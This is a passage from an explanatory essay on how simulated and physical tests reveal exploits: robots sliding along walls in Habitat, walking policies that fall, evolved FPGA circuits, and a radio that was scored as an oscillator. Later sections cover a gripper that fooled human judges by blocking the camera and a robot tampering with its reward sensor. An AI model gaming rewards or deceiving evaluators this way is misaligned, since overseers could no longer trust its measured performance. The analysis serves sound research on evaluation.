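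The search did not find the best possible gait in either setting, which covered about 1,500 millimetres in each. Transferability measures how closely a gait's performance in simulation matches its performance on the robot, so a gait that does much better on the robot also gets a low score. The approach avoids exploits by giving up every solution that the simulator cannot predict, including good ones.

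Mouret and colleagues also point out that their method needs only a slow, accurate evaluation and a fast, partly accurate one. The slow evaluation could cover many situations and the fast one a few. The physical robot is then the more accurate of two tests, and testing under a wider set of deployment conditions could take its place.

### A navigation robot that cut corners

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether a policy that beats another in Habitat, a widely used simulator of indoor spaces, will also beat it on a robot. In their task, PointGoal navigation, a robot gets the coordinates of a goal in a room it has never seen. At each step it can turn 30 degrees left or right, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 200 steps.

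The robot was a LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled machine with a camera. The team arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat, so every physical run had a matching simulated run with the same start and goal. Nine policies, all trained only in simulation but with different sensors and simulator settings, each made 45 runs on the robot and 45 in the simulator, 810 in total. The physical runs took 40.5 hours.

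The team then calculated the correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones. A value near 1 means that simulated scores predict real ones well, and a value near 0 means that they barely predict them at all. With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation for success rate was 0.18. All but one policy succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while their success rates on the robot varied widely.

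A major cause was that simulated robots in Habitat slid along walls instead of stopping when they hit them, so policies learned to drive into obstacles at an angle and slip around the corners. The scoring also favored this behavior. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even when the line passed through a wall, so a path could be scored as shorter than any route a physical robot could take.

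With sliding disabled, the correlation between simulated and real success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.844. The correlation for SPL, a score that gives a successful run more credit the closer its path is to the shortest one, rose from 0.603 to 0.875. The team had also tried adding different amounts of noise to the robot's movements, but the best setting had no noise, and neither did the competition setting. The policies were also identical, so the correlations rose because sliding was disabled.

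Two of the policies, both of which estimated distances from ordinary colour images, show what changed. The figures are their SPL scores in the scanned room.

| Policy | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Trained without sliding, with movement noise | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The simulator ranks the two policies in the opposite order from the robot when sliding is allowed, but in the same order when it is not. Such a reversal is what Bhamidipaty and colleagues define as model exploitation. Of the 36 pairs among the nine policies, 9 had opposite orders with sliding and 5 without. Each policy had only 45 physical runs, so chance could explain some of these reversals, possibly including the one in the table.

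The correlation of 0.844 also deserves some caution, because the team chose the simulator settings using the same nine policies it then used to calculate that figure. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that data used to fit a simulator cannot also show that the fit is accurate. The result is still convincing because the team had found a specific error, and removing it improved the predictions.

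Kadian and colleagues write that sliding policies "fail disastrously" on the robot, but the policies' average scores are less extreme than that suggests. The three policies trained with sliding had real SPL scores of 0.58, 0.61 and 0.64, so each reached the goal in at least 58 per cent of its runs. The six trained without sliding ranged from 0.33 to 0.74 and averaged 0.55. The two groups also trained with different amounts of movement noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. Still, the sliding policies had evidently learned to navigate as well as to exploit sliding, and classifying a whole policy as an exploit or a legitimate solution is too coarse here.

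The simulator's error also raised the scores of policies that had trained without it and so had never learned to seek it out. One of these policies scored 0.53 on a large collection of scanned buildings when the simulator made it stop at walls, and 0.78 when the simulator let it slide along them.

Making a simulator more realistic does not always make it more useful. The movement noise in this study came from motion-capture measurements of real robots, yet the simulator predicted the LoCoBot best with that noise turned off. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Truong and colleagues that less detailed simulation can improve navigation on real robots. The physical robot can be the right standard for judging a simulator's predictions even if the simulator should not copy it in every detail.

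Researchers have since made similar comparisons for robot arms. *Physical AI* describes SIMPLER, which builds simulated versions of real set-ups and checks whether policies rank in the same order in simulation as on the robots. It gives a misordered pair more weight when the policies' real success rates are further apart, a weighting much like the tolerance ε in the relaxed definition of exploitation. Another method, SureSim, estimates the simulator's bias from a few paired real and simulated trials, then uses that estimate to correct many more simulated trials. It needs 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials for a similarly precise estimate of real performance. The correction holds only for the policies and conditions that the researchers tested.

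### Did physics or a safety rule stop the sliding?

Kadian and colleagues say that sliding fails because the robot's bump sensors make it stop when it touches an obstacle. They also say that Habitat's collisions do not accurately reflect real-world physics or the safety precautions a robot may use. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

If physics is responsible, friction with the wall would hold the robot in place whatever its software did. That is not obvious, because a robot that meets a smooth wall at a shallow angle may well scrape along it, depending on the wall's surface and the grip of the wheels. If the bump sensors are responsible, the LoCoBot stopped because somebody had programmed it to stop. Repeating the runs with the bump sensors switched off could show which explanation is right, but Kadian and colleagues report no such trial. *Out of the Box*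 (2021), which also used a LoCoBot, found that policies trained with sliding tended to get stuck when the physical robot tried to slide. This confirms the failure but does not identify its cause.

The diagnostic claim holds under either explanation, because a simulator of a LoCoBot should include the rules that the LoCoBot follows, and this one was wrong about the robot. The explanation matters more for the claim that reality determines what counts as legitimate. If a safety rule stopped the sliding, no law of nature ruled out the shortcut, and the same policy might succeed on a robot with a soft bumper and a more permissive rule, as it did in the invented warehouse with padded walls. Whoever wrote the rule also intended the robot to stop driving after it hit something. The hardware trial may have caught this exploit only because engineers had built their intentions into the hardware.

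The team also chose other parts of the physical test. The simulated robot always had its exact position, which no indoor robot has, so the team replaced the LoCoBot's arm with a laser scanner that located the robot to within about 7 centimetres. The team used tall cardboard boxes as obstacles because both the scanner and the camera could detect them easily, unlike tables and chairs with thin legs. The same software defined the task and calculated the scores in both settings, and switching between them took a single line of code. Kadian and colleagues describe this as treating reality as "just another simulator".

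*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that an experiment can be partly simulated and partly real. A test may combine a real vehicle with simulated traffic, for example. The LoCoBot trials used real wheels and real walls, but the room was simplified and the robot had unusually good information about its position. The trials are good evidence about how Habitat handled collisions, but much weaker evidence about how well any of the policies would navigate a furnished home. Kadian and colleagues advise against using their room to measure navigation performance.

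### Eighty falls and no robot

Singh's audit of learned simulators for the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, found a larger gap between predicted and tested behaviour. Singh trained walking policies inside three networks that had learned from 200 seconds of recorded walking in which the robot never fell. Inside the networks, at most 0.2 per cent of the policies' episodes ended in a fall. When Singh tested the policies in what the audit calls physics, each of them fell in all 80 of its episodes.

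A network trained without examples of falls cannot learn what leads to one. Training pushed the policies into movements 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a competent policy, and the networks still predicted successful walking for these movements. Even when Singh gave the networks the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12 per cent of cases. The imagined rewards were misleading too. The three policies earned between 3.79 and 5.13 inside their networks. A policy trained inside the network released by the original developers earned only 2.07, but it fell in just 10 per cent of its test episodes.

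"Physics" here means Singh's hand-built model in the MuJoCo physics engine, and no part of the study used a robot. The recording also came from a simulator, which Singh inferred from resets at which every joint speed was exactly zero. A second simulator was trained on the recording, and Singh used the third, the MuJoCo model, to judge the results. Policies trained inside a learned model of a video game can fail in the same way, although a game has no physical counterpart.

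The verdict is still credible, mainly because Singh ran a control that showed a good policy could pass the test. The original developers' walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the MuJoCo model, and it followed speed commands about as accurately as in the recording. But when Singh replayed the recorded commands in the model, the simulated robot drifted so far from the recorded motion within two seconds that predicting no movement at all would have been more accurate. A reference environment can evidently be wrong in detail and still be accurate enough to distinguish policies that walk from policies that fall. We can only infer that the three policies would also fall on a real ANYmal D, but the inference is safe.

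The test model also had the weakness that undermines the intent claim. In another part of the study, Singh compared the released network with eight compressed copies. Policies trained in the two most damaged copies stood still and ignored every command. They never fell, and they ranked third and fourth out of nine by the reward Singh had planned to use. Singh then introduced a score that distinguishes walking from standing. Testing on a physical ANYmal D would not have exposed this problem, because standing still also works on a real robot.

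A last experiment in the audit suggests that a closer match to the reference does not reliably prevent exploitation. Singh made 18 copies of the released network and trained each one a little further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 then predicted a competent walker's motion in that model more accurately over short periods than the original did, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed the walking test. Accuracy on a good policy's movements is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when training exploits errors elsewhere in the network's predictions. How well the developers' policy walked when run inside each network was a better guide.

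### Four kinds of gap

A policy can fail on a robot for many reasons, so engineers need a way to sort them. *Physical AI* divides the reality gap into four parts and gives each its own method of diagnosis. The examples in the first two rows come from cases discussed earlier.

| Gap | What differs | How to identify it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How the robot and objects move | Replay the same commands in both settings and compare the motion | A real bin is much lighter than the simulated one |
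| Observation | What the sensors report | Compare readings in matched situations and measure delays | A simulated light sensor is noisier than the real one |
| Distribution | Which objects, layouts and starting positions occur | Break the results down by condition | The robot meets a layout absent from its training |
| Objective | What counts as success | Check recorded successes against physical outcomes | A part reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture |

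Not all of these gaps indicate exploits. A policy that fails because a layout is unfamiliar was trained too narrowly and hasn't relied on anything false. Errors in dynamics or observation may help a policy, harm it or make no difference, and the policy can exploit only the ones that help. A hardware trial is most likely to miss a gap in the objective, because the trial usually keeps the simulation's scoring rule.

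*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the problem differently, into observation, action, transition and reward. The action gap covers commands that work in simulation but do not have the same effect on the robot. The LoCoBot's sliding failed because of an action gap if its bump sensors cancelled the command to move forward, or because of a transition gap if friction held the robot against the wall. *Physical AI* counts faults in motors and their control under dynamics, so both explanations would probably fall into that category. Neither scheme has a category for exploits.

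*Physical AI* illustrates the process of elimination with an imagined fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the robots approach and grasp correctly, but the drawers stall. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the robot makes the same approach and opens the drawer easily. Because the simulation reproduces the approach but not the stall, the problem is most likely in the simulated drawer, not the robot's vision or grip. Force-sensor measurements then reveal a soft-closing mechanism and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. The engineers add both, retrain the policy and test it on drawers at this site and others.

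The original policy had pulled the drawer in the ordinary way, so its failure, like the failures with the light plastic bin, involved no exploit.

### What failure and success on hardware can establish

A failure on hardware is good evidence of a simulator error once experimenters have ruled out other explanations. They need to know that the robot and its sensors were working and that the test conditions matched the simulated ones. A policy known to be good, which Singh had, helps show that the test can be passed. The most persuasive step is to change the suspected feature of the simulator and check whether the simulator then predicts the failure, as Kadian and colleagues did with sliding.

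When the only serious doubt about a surprising result is whether the simulator is right, success on hardware can settle it. In 2016 the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna described Melvin, a program that designs experiments in quantum optics. It combines simulated parts such as crystals, mirrors and beam splitters in many arrangements and calculates the state of light each would produce. One of its designs appeared to produce a state that Krenn thought was impossible with the parts available, and he first suspected a mistake in the program. He later realised that the design extended a little-used technique from the early 1990s. Physicists have since built experiments from Melvin's designs and observed the predicted effects.

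Krenn's analysis had already removed much of the doubt, and the laboratory results removed the rest. The results could also come close to establishing legitimacy, because the physicists had stated their goal almost completely. They wanted a particular quantum state from standard optical parts, arranged in any way.

People who want a robot to cross a room usually have other requirements they don't state, and a sim-to-real test can miss violations of them. If the LoCoBot had had no bump sensors and the laboratory walls had been smooth enough to slide along, the policies might have cut corners on the robot much as they did in Habitat. The correlation between simulated and real success could then have been high from the start, and the test would not have revealed that the robot was scraping along the walls.

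## Experiments that let search run on physical circuits

A solution can score well on physical hardware and still be an exploit. In the 1990s, researchers in *evolvable hardware*, who use evolutionary search to design electronic circuits, ran searches entirely on hardware. These searches had no simulator errors to rely on, and every high score came from how a real circuit behaved. Yet some of the circuits scored well without doing the task, and others did it only under conditions close to those in which they had evolved.

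### How a search runs on a chip

The usual tool is a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire by writing to its memory. It holds a grid of small, identical cells. A few bits of memory determine which neighbours each cell takes inputs from, which logical function it computes and where it sends the result. A string of bits for the whole grid therefore specifies a circuit, and loading the string onto the chip builds that circuit in silicon.

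The search starts from a population of random strings. A computer loads each one, feeds test signals to the chip, measures the output and turns the measurement into a score called *fitness*. High-scoring strings produce more offspring, which inherit their bits with a few random changes and sometimes a stretch from a second parent. The string corresponds to a policy, and its environment is the chip, the measuring equipment and anything else in the room that affects them.

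In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (1995), Thompson, Harvey and Husbands explained the appeal of running search on physical circuits. A simulation that captures semiconductor physics in enough detail may take as long as the real trials, or may not be feasible at all. Human designers also impose rules, such as a global clock that keeps every part in step, so that they can analyse their circuits. A search that judges circuits only by their behaviour can do without those rules.

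### Thompson's tone discriminator

The best-known circuit of this kind distinguishes two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, wanted its output to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The task would be trivial with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the waves have periods of 0.1 and 1 millisecond. Many people told Thompson it would not work, because the circuit had to tell apart durations tens of thousands of times longer than the delay through a cell.

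The search used a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a chip with 4,096 cells. Each string had 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, and the population had 50 strings. To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If i_t is the integrator's reading for burst t, then

fitness = (1/10) · |k₁ · (sum of i_t over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of i_t over the 10 kHz bursts)|.

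The score is high when the average output differs greatly between the tones. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than one per cent. With equal constants, a circuit that merely passed its input straight to its output earned a little fitness, because the integrator treated the two frequencies slightly differently, and the search got stuck on such circuits. This small exploit existed only on the hardware. Thompson removed it before the experiment proper by changing the score, adjusting the constants until such circuits earned zero.

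Each evaluation took about five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100.

To find which cells mattered, Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active, and several of those had no connection through which they could have influenced the output. Fixing most of these unconnected cells had a small effect, such as a stray pulse or a slight delay, but fixing one of them degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring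 or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip's case had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C during evolution, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that 10-degree range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the faster tone began dropping briefly to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the problem was with the slower tone instead. Temperature changes shift the range of frequencies at which the output switches over, and a large enough shift puts one of the two tones inside that range.

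A circuit's performance also depended on its position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 block of the same chip, the previously fittest circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new position, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance.

### How the circuit measures time

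Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later tried to explain how the circuit worked. They found that its output changes only when the input wave falls from high to low, and settles within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. By then the circuit has somehow registered whether the preceding pulse lasted 50 or 500 microseconds. Yet the circuit appears inactive while the pulse is high. Every loop in it settles to a fixed state within tens of nanoseconds, power consumption drops to its resting level, and a purpose-built detector found no short signals circulating.

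The researchers simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, but the simulation never distinguished the tones. They also rebuilt it from separate small chips, and that version failed too. Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance in the FPGA slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, leaving a trace of the pulse's length, but they could not confirm it. They understood the rest fairly well. The trace changes how one part of the circuit oscillates just after the pulse, and other parts turn the difference into a steady output. This last step depends on precise delays along a few paths, and the mysterious unconnected cells all lie on or next to those paths.

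The circuit performed worse on another chip of the same model. Strange as the circuit is, the analysis showed that it is very unlikely to run well for months and then change its behaviour without warning, because every high half of the input wave resets the whole circuit to the same logical state.

The circuit works on hardware but fails in simulation, the reverse of the usual sim-to-real result. Nobody calls the circuit an exploit of the chip, as engineers would have to if they treated the simulator as the reference, because the simulation was an attempt to copy the chip and evidently left something out. To that extent, the diagnostic claim that reality reveals errors in simulators holds up well. Such a gap can also be the goal. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field, Gordon and Bentley describe a method by Stoica and colleagues that tests some circuits in each generation on hardware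 and the others in simulation. Its main purpose was to find circuits that work in both, but Stoica and colleagues also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently on hardware, to find designs that no simulator would have predicted.

### An oscillator that was a radio

Layzell also ran evolution on a board of his own design, the Evolvable Motherboard, which connects plug-in components through a matrix of electronic switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz *oscillator*, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself. The experiment used ten transistors and none of the capacitors that designers normally use to set the frequency.

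Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary runs Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore gave credit for any output at all, even noise. Let a be the average strength of the output and f its average frequency over 20 samples, and let f_min and f_max be the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples. Then

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and fitness = a otherwise,

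where k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target, and the ratio f_min / f_max penalises a frequency that wanders. Layzell chose the 60 Hz limit because British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz, and he did not want to reward circuits for picking up the hum.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with an unstable frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Each score was based on 20 samples covering only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

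A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuits used the board's printed tracks as an aerial and connected them to an open switch, whose enormous resistance kept the current very low. Layzell had anticipated and excluded one signal in the laboratory's air, but the search produced circuits that used another.

Even the real oscillators depended on incidental details of their physical setup. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 per cent, in an experiment that had defined success as coming within 1 per cent of the target. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, apparently because they were sensitive to tiny disturbances in their voltage supply. When Layzell loaded one of these circuits onto the board again, it oscillated whether the iron was on or off,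 but only if he set the switches in their original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, which only that order produced.

In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while his oscilloscope was connected. They used its internal resistance of 10 million ohms as a path to zero volts. He confirmed this explanation in a simulator, where the circuit worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. Simulation thus helped to diagnose a dependence that had arisen on hardware, whereas hardware is normally used to check simulations.

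### Failing the task and failing elsewhere

The radio and the tone discriminator have different faults. The radio never did its task, because Layzell wanted a circuit that generates a wave and this one amplified a wave from somewhere else. The discriminator did what Thompson wanted in the place and at the temperatures where he had been testing it.

Different checks reveal the two faults. Observing the radio's output for longer than 2 milliseconds shows that it fails, even on the original board in the original room with the computers switched on, so a second site is unnecessary. Observing the discriminator for longer in its original position only confirms that it works. Its limits appear when the chip, the position or the temperature changes.

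A similar measurement fault occurred on FPGAs. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports oscillators that met their fitness goal by *aliasing* a harmonic, or whole-number multiple, of the target frequency. Equipment that samples a fast wave too rarely can register it as a slower one, much as a wheel on film can seem to turn slowly. These circuits therefore oscillated too fast but were scored as if they had hit the target. Layzell had guarded against this by measuring frequency with a hardware converter, though this made no difference to the radios.

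A circuit can both score well without doing the intended task and depend on the chip and temperature it evolved on. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, repeated this sort of experiment on modern Lattice chips. They scored an oscillator by counting its pulses over one second and comparing the count with a target, which did not measure the spacing between pulses. The winning circuit reached the maximum score, but its output was a steady high voltage with dips at irregular intervals, and on later readings the count was off by as much as 100 pulses a second. When the team loaded the same string onto three other chips of the same model, two produced no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped,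 and in a refrigerator the output took several minutes to appear. Both times, normal behaviour resumed once the chip returned to its usual temperature.

Bird and Layzell present the radio as a success of another kind, because the search had built a sensor that nobody had specified. They know of only one earlier device like it, which the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed current between electrodes in a dish of iron salts, where metal threads grew and dissolved, and supplied more current whenever the device responded usefully. After about half a day, it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly produce a new sense, since its programmer has to decide beforehand which influences exist in it. This rightly won't satisfy an engineer who needs a 25 kHz oscillator, but the two sides accept the same measurements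 and disagree only about what the circuit is for.

### Why nothing can exploit physics itself

Thompson considered the discriminator's dependence on the chip's physics a merit. He praised the circuit for "a greater respect for the natural properties of the implementation medium" than conventional designs have, and thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon to do the same job. By his account, he evolved circuits on real hardware so that the search could use whatever the silicon does, not to run an idealised model faster.

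The engineers at Xilinx designed groups of transistors to behave as logic gates, with outputs of 0 or 1. In Thompson's circuit, the same groups act as amplifiers whose voltages vary continuously. What counts as an exploit depends on the designer's intentions, so the circuit is an exploit of the chip if the designer is Xilinx and a legitimate solution if it is Thompson. The silicon and its behaviour are the same in both cases, so physics cannot determine which it is.

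Dharna and colleagues put the radio in the same category as simulator bugs. They are right that the search kept whatever raised the score in both cases, but the remedies are different. When a physics engine flings a can out of a basket, its programmers can correct the engine to match how real cans behave. Nobody can correct the way a circuit-board track picks up radio waves, and there is no more accurate physics to correct it against. Layzell could instead have changed things that people had chosen, by shielding the board, sampling for longer than 2 milliseconds, or no longer rewarding noise once the search was under way.

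Layzell's search and Thompson's each exploited a mistake about particular circuits, not a mistake in physics. Layzell's score treated a strong, briefly steady signal as a sign of oscillation. Thompson's search exploited digital designers' assumption that cells affect each other only through their connections.

The phrase "exploiting physics" is harmless as shorthand for "exploiting our assumptions about physics", but it suggests that the physical world can be at fault in the way a simulator can. That makes it seem natural to look for a truer environment to check the physical world against. A circuit that evolved on a chip can only be checked in other physical environments, and somebody has to choose among them.

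### Which physical test counts

A defender of the sim-to-real test can reply that physical tests still exposed these circuits. Thompson's second block of cells was physical, and so were the light bulb, the open windows and Layzell's replacement transistors. On this view, the only mistake was to stop testing too soon.

Most of that is true. Probably no one could have discovered the discriminator's temperature limits by reasoning about its wiring, since Thompson and Layzell could not fully explain how it works. But the circuit's perfect score in its original position was also a physical result, so the two tests conflict in the same way as the invented laboratory and padded warehouse.

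When Thompson moved the evolved population to a new block of the chip, the circuit that had been fittest fell behind one that had ranked below it. After 100 more generations there, Thompson moved the population back. The circuit that had become fittest in the new block then lost ground, and a different one performed perfectly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues define model exploitation by this kind of rank reversal, but here the reversals occurred between two corners of the same chip, both equally real and neither a simulation of the other.

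Testing an evolved circuit on a second chip is useful when engineers want a design they can copy, as they normally do. Thompson eventually wanted that too, and called over-specialised circuits the outstanding problem with unconstrained evolution. But some projects don't need copies. Gordon and Bentley describe one that used evolution to tune filters for mobile telephones. Manufactured analogue components always differ slightly from their specifications, so the search adjusted the circuit to compensate, which allowed manufacturers to use cheaper parts. Whitley and colleagues mention similar work from 2006 on chips whose clock signals arrived out of step, where evolution adjusted the timing after manufacture. Such methods should produce settings that suit only one chip, so trying those settings on a second chip would not be a useful test.

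A circuit that works only in a narrow temperature range is also much less of a problem if the device can evolve a new one when conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes space-mission electronics that would redesign and reconfigure their own circuits during operation, in places colder than −220 °C or hotter than 470 °C.

No circuit works everywhere, so someone still has to choose the conditions under which to judge it. Conventional digital circuits keep working as they warm up and then fail abruptly near their thermal limits, but people don't treat this as evidence that the circuits were exploiting cooler temperatures. Even an ordinary design can behave differently on chips of the same model. Before evolving anything, Whitley and colleagues loaded a simple hand-built oscillator onto four chips, where it ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. That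 spread would be acceptable for a blinking light but not for a radio transmitter. The circuit's intended use therefore determines both the range of conditions in which it should work and how much variation is acceptable.

Digital design has such a range built in. As Gordon and Bentley explain, the manufacturer guarantees that within stated operating conditions the cells will behave like logic gates, provided the designer follows certain rules about timing. A design that follows the rules can then move from chip to chip. Thompson had set the rules aside and lost the guarantee along with them, so he had to find another way to say where his circuits should work. (Modern engineering standards also put operating ranges in writing.)

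### Evolving for a range of conditions

Thompson proposed scoring each candidate circuit on how well it performed across a range of chips and operating conditions. He planned to take about ten nominally identical FPGAs from separate batches, so that they would differ as much as possible, and hold them at various permissible supply voltages and at different temperatures, using electric heat pumps. The equipment would load each candidate onto all the chips and run them in parallel, so the extra tests would not slow the search down.

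The idea is close to Jakobi's advice to vary whatever a robot's controller should not depend on, except that Thompson would vary real chips instead of a simulator's settings. It has the same limitation, because the search can still rely on anything that stays constant across all ten chips, including any shared measuring equipment. For example, if all ten chips were in the same room as the computers, the search could still produce a circuit that works as a radio and picks up the computers' signals. Thompson wrote that success was not certain, because no set-up could cover every combination of conditions, but he thought it possible to make general solutions easier for evolution to find than specialised ones.

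Thompson carried out a version of the plan in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), and Thompson and Layzell continued in the same direction in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). According to Gordon and Bentley's summary of the five-chip experiment, Thompson began with the tone discriminator and listed the factors that affected its performance: temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and position on the chip. He called the permitted range of all these the *operational envelope*. He then let the final population from the 1996 experiment evolve further on five FPGAs held at the limits of the envelope.

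A degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases. Gordon and Bentley stress that nothing guaranteed this, since the search never encountered most of the conditions inside the envelope. They contrast it with attempts to evolve circuits that multiply small numbers, where circuits evolved on some of the possible inputs failed to generalise to the rest. Testing at the extremes seems to have worked for temperature and voltage because their effects on this circuit were gradual. In Thompson's measurements with the light bulb and the open windows, the switching frequencies shifted steadily one way or the other, and a circuit that works at both extremes of such a shift will probably work in between. Multiplication lacks this gradual change, so a correct result for one pair of numbers doesn't indicate whether the circuit will multiply the next pair correctly.

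## Cases where physical measurement misleads: sensors, cameras and human judges

The reading from a hardware trial can be misleading. Layzell's evolved radio scored well as an oscillator because his equipment sampled its output for only two milliseconds. Robots can earn misleading scores in the same way, because their actions are always measured or judged through a sensor, a camera or a person.

### A gripper in front of the camera

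In the best-known robot example, the human judges were fooled rather than the instruments. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for training a system on human judgements instead of a written reward. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The program fits a reward function to these choices, trains a policy on it, and selects further pairs for comparison where it is most uncertain. In one task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

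The robot was almost certainly simulated. OpenAI lists simulated robotics and Atari games as the test domains, and the accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, also mentions Atari games and simulated robot locomotion. But the trick didn't depend on an error in the simulated physics. As Dharna and colleagues point out, the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint. A real gripper in front of a real camera would look much the same, so the policy could pass a sim-to-real test if people judged the physical trial from that angle too. OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the physics, by adding thick white lines to the scene that helped the evaluators judge depth.

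The sim-to-real test therefore has to distinguish scores from outcomes, because either can transfer without the other. A *score transfers* when a policy that scored well in simulation also scores well on hardware. An *outcome transfers* when the hardware achieves what the score was supposed to measure.

| Score on hardware | Wanted outcome on hardware | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Achieved | A Khepera robot turns the right way in all 60 trials in a physical maze |
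| High | Not achieved | A real gripper blocks the camera's view, and judges count a grasp (hypothetical) |
| Low | Achieved | A robot folds a sock, but an automatic detector misses it |
| Low | Not achieved | A four-legged robot's gait covers 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the robot |

The test compares scores, so it cannot by itself distinguish a real grasp from an apparent one, or a folded sock that the detector missed from an unfolded one.

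### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put this distinction into mathematical form. They write Ṙ(s) for the true reward of a state s, and R̂(s) for the *observed reward*, the number that reaches the learning system. A *corruption function* C connects the two:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

The subscript in C_s means the corruption can vary by state. Where the measurement works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading whatever the true reward is.

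To see why this is hard for the robot to correct, suppose it can spend its time in the kitchen, the hall or the shower, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Place | Observed reward | True reward if the shower breaks the sensor | True reward in a mirror-image case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Shower | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the shower breaks the sensor, a robot that stands there for 100 steps observes a total reward of 100 but earns a true reward of 0, when it could have earned 80 in the kitchen. The readings would be exactly the same if the sensor were right about the shower and reported the opposite of the truth everywhere else, though anyone who knows what water does to electronics will dismiss that possibility.

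For any plan lasting 100 steps, the robot's true rewards in the two cases add up to 100. The best possible totals are 80 and 100, so the robot's shortfalls from them add up to 80, and at least one must be 40 or more. Splitting its time equally between the kitchen and the shower gives a shortfall of 40 in each case, which is the best any plan can guarantee.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They find this unsurprising because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the readings and the truth. Something other than the readings therefore has to rule out the mirror-image case, no matter how many readings are collected in real rooms.

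Their positive results assume that some states are safe, such as being back in a laboratory where the designers have made it virtually certain that the reward is uncorrupted. They also assume a limit on how many other states can be corrupt. The laboratory is no more physical than the shower, but it has special status because people have checked its measurements.

Even under these assumptions, an agent that uses Bayesian reasoning to allow for corruption can do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues have more success with agents that get richer data, such as stories or a supervisor's separate evaluations. Such an agent can learn about the shower from someone outside it, so it doesn't have to trust a wet sensor. They also find that adding randomness to an agent's choices can help when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, because the agent then no longer goes straight to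 the state with the highest reading.

### Does the reward come from the outcome or the signal?

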